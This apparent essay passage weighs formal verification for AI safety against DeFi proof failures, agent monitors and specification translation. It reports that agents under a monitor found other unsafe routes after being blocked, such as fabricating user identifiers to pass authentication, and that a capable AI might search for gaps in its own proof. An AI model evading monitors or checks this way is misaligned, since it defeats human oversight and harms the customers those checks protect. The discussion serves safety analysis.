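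Blocking most unsafe actions also does not ensure that agents complete their tasks safely. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, agents handled customers' transactions under written policies while a monitor blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After the monitor blocked one route, they found other unsafe ones, such as making up user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

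Arithmetic explains part of this. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task, and the monitor independently catches each with probability 0.94, it catches all ten only 54% of the time. The 5% figure is even lower, partly because unfinished tasks also count as failures. The agents' detours are more interesting, because they show that a rule about single actions doesn't guarantee that the whole task meets a requirement. They resemble the pool whose only rule limited new loans, which left borrowers free to take back their collateral.

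A better-designed monitor can do much more. Agent-C, another system in the survey, enforces rules about sequences of actions and makes the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. This is good evidence that developers can enforce the rules they write for an agent, but not that those rules are the right ones.

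These figures need some caution, and the survey is more useful for the kinds of failure it describes than for how often they occur. Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest of four certainty ratings to seven of the nine main claims they assessed, and each of the seven rests on one or two studies. When they repeated their search in September 2026 to check the selection, they found only 13 of the 38 studies and ten eligible ones the first search had missed.

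### AI that looks for the gap

One reason to be more sceptical of safety proofs for AI than for smart contracts is that a capable AI system might look for ways around its own proof, which a smart contract doesn't do. People can also use such systems to attack other software.

In a research project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents examine recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws, and the agents found weaknesses. The researchers tested only in simulation, never on a live blockchain. The contracts were "verified" only in the block explorer's sense, so the result doesn't bear on the strength of formal proofs, but it does show that AI can find weaknesses that a program's developers had not thought of.

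This changes what one can infer from a history without attacks. Suppose each search has a 1% chance of finding a gap in a model. If a handful of experts look for the gap over the years, they will probably miss it. After 100 independent searches, the chance that somebody has found it is 63%. By making many searches practical, automation therefore raises d, the probability that an adversary can do something the model leaves out, even if the program and its proof stay the same.

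Defenders can run the same searches first, as Xiao and colleagues recommend, and developers can repair gaps before release, before they cause any losses. However, a search in a simulator can find only weaknesses that the simulator contains. Such a search might have found Balancer's rounding error, which was in the code, but it could hardly have found that MakerDAO's bidders would run out of DAI during a crash unless somebody had already thought to simulate that.

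If the verified system is itself the searcher, the safest requirements are those that hold whatever it tries. The helicopter test suggests that confinement is one of them. A requirement that assumes the system's users won't be persuaded of something is much less safe, because the system can influence whether that assumption stays true.

### Narrow proofs and undeclared doubts

The six incidents with verified code only partly support another reply, that many DeFi proofs were narrow because of a choice or a budget and so are weak evidence of what proofs could do. In two of them, Balancer's loss and MakerDAO's faulty equation, a stronger specification would plausibly have exposed the flaw. Two others, at Uniswap and Aave, were composition failures, where a larger budget would have helped if somebody had spent it on reading other people's code. The remaining two, MakerDAO's auctions and the fixed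 prices on Morpho, came from false assumptions about bidders and a token's value, which more work on the same proofs would not have made true.

Guaranteed safe AI has a better answer to these last two cases because it requires modellers to state their uncertainty. None of the DeFi proofs discussed here came with a world model with stated uncertainty. The losses are therefore evidence about proofs that do not model the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues would agree that such proofs are not enough.

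If four bidders in MakerDAO's auctions are each out of action one day in 20, and their failures are independent, the auctions will have no bidders one day in 160,000. A modeller who doesn't know whether the failures are independent should include every possible relation between them. In the worst case, all four bidders always fail together, and the auctions have no bidders one day in 20, or about 18 days a year. From that figure, MakerDAO's designers would have seen that they needed to set a minimum price. They could have found the problem without predicting a pandemic if they had admitted that they didn't know how the failures were related.

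The modeller still has to realise that bidders might be missing, and has to get the 1 in 20 figure right, including for days when ether is collapsing. To cover what happened at Bonzo Lend, a model would have had to allow for the price feed failing completely, not just for modest errors.

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* likens the proposed world models to those structural engineers use to calculate forces and tolerances in buildings. Engineers' models are also imperfect, and engineers build in safety margins. But they know roughly how large their errors are, because they have measured the materials and observed many bridges in use. Nobody has a comparable record for the effects of advice from a new AI system.

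### Do cheaper proofs bring better specifications?

The most topical reply is that DeFi's proofs were written when proofs were slow and expensive to produce. Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that formal verification was uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft, and predicted that AI would make it mainstream. Anthropic's project on 123 libraries has since supported the prediction, at least on cost.

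How much this helps depends on how much of the work was finding proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) separates two bottlenecks, writing the specification and finding the proof. Published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, so automation can remove a great deal of proof work. The proof of seL4 took far longer than its code, so fully automating the proof would have removed most of the effort. But Trail of Bits attributes 80% of the work of testing a smart contract to writing good invariants. If the same share applied to proving properties of a contract, fully automating the proofs would remove only a fifth of the work.

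Writing a specification can be slow even when experts know exactly what they mean. The same paper cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians checked a difficult theorem by computer. A team took a month to translate just the *statement* of the key intermediate theorem into the proof language Lean. Unlike mathematicians, who agree on what a theorem means, depositors, borrowers and developers may not agree on what a lending pool is for.

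Cheaper proofs do improve specifications indirectly:

- Engineers can afford to attempt stronger rules, and a failed attempt may expose a flaw, as the attempt to prove MakerDAO's equation did.
- They can keep the real arithmetic in the model, which Certora had replaced at Balancer.
- They can afford mutation testing on a much larger scale.
- They can repeat the proof after every change. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that when requirements change, people have to redo much of the verification. Its author, a formal-methods specialist working with a fleet of AI agents, found that at AI speed machine checking became essential to productivity instead of a cost. The author does not claim that one person's experience is typical.

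Somebody still has to decide what the rules should be. AI could also help with that by translating people's intentions into formal rules, but a well-formed translation can mean the wrong thing. Suppose a manager says, "Don't pay an invoice until I've approved it." A model might translate this as "no payment happens before its approval" or as "every payment has an approval at some point". The second rule lets an agent pay before the manager approves, and a verifier that checks the agent against that rule would not detect the mistranslation.

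Dantas and colleagues report how often this happened on one benchmark, in which language models translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced well-formed output 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. So in about 71% of cases, a computer would accept the output even though its meaning was wrong. The best specially trained model got 34.2% right.

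GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The benchmark also covers planning tasks rather than safety rules. The difficulty of noticing the errors will last longer than these figures. The researchers could count wrong translations because they had the right ones to compare them with, which somebody writing the rules for a new system doesn't have. The survey's best remedies are to break a complicated requirement into simpler parts and to have the model ask the user what an ambiguous phrase means, which reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. However good the translator is, a user who has never thought about invoices that arrive twice won't mention them.

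AI also increases the amount of software that needs a specification. Ammann (2026) writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to check it has not kept pace. If the amount of code grows tenfold, people have ten times as many specifications to write or review, even if proofs take no effort. A report from Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, calls good specifications a longstanding problem and predicts that writing and maintaining them will become an essential skill for software engineers.

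Easier proofs improve world models less than they improve specifications. A verifier could usefully check a lending pool against a thousand models of the market, and its designers could learn from the failures which assumptions matter most. But if all the models come from the same price history, they may all leave out the same crash. ARIA wants to use AI to speed up mathematical modelling as well as proof, and names infrastructure and autonomous control among the uses. Engineers in those fields can measure what they are modelling. Where engineers can't take such measurements, faster modelling would give them more hypotheses but not the observations needed to choose between them.

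### What experts would verify first

Security specialists who favour formal verification of AI tend to propose it for narrow requirements. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, behind sharing information about incidents, which ranked second, and rules for what AI agents may access, which ranked third.

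The ninth item covers provable mechanisms to prevent "specific dangerous or unaligned AI actions", such as copying data out without authorisation. Data leaving a server is an event inside a computer system, so the property can be almost the same as the requirement, as with the helicopter's partition. The participants set the ranking, not the authors, but one of the authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper discloses that this recommendation could enlarge the company's market.

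For a RAND report of June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving consulted experts about a related use of formal methods. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they examined whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". That infrastructure is ordinary software and hardware, for which seL4 and CompCert are encouraging precedents. Verifying it would strengthen the trusted base of the chatbot that advises on medicines, but the chatbot could still recommend the wrong medicine.
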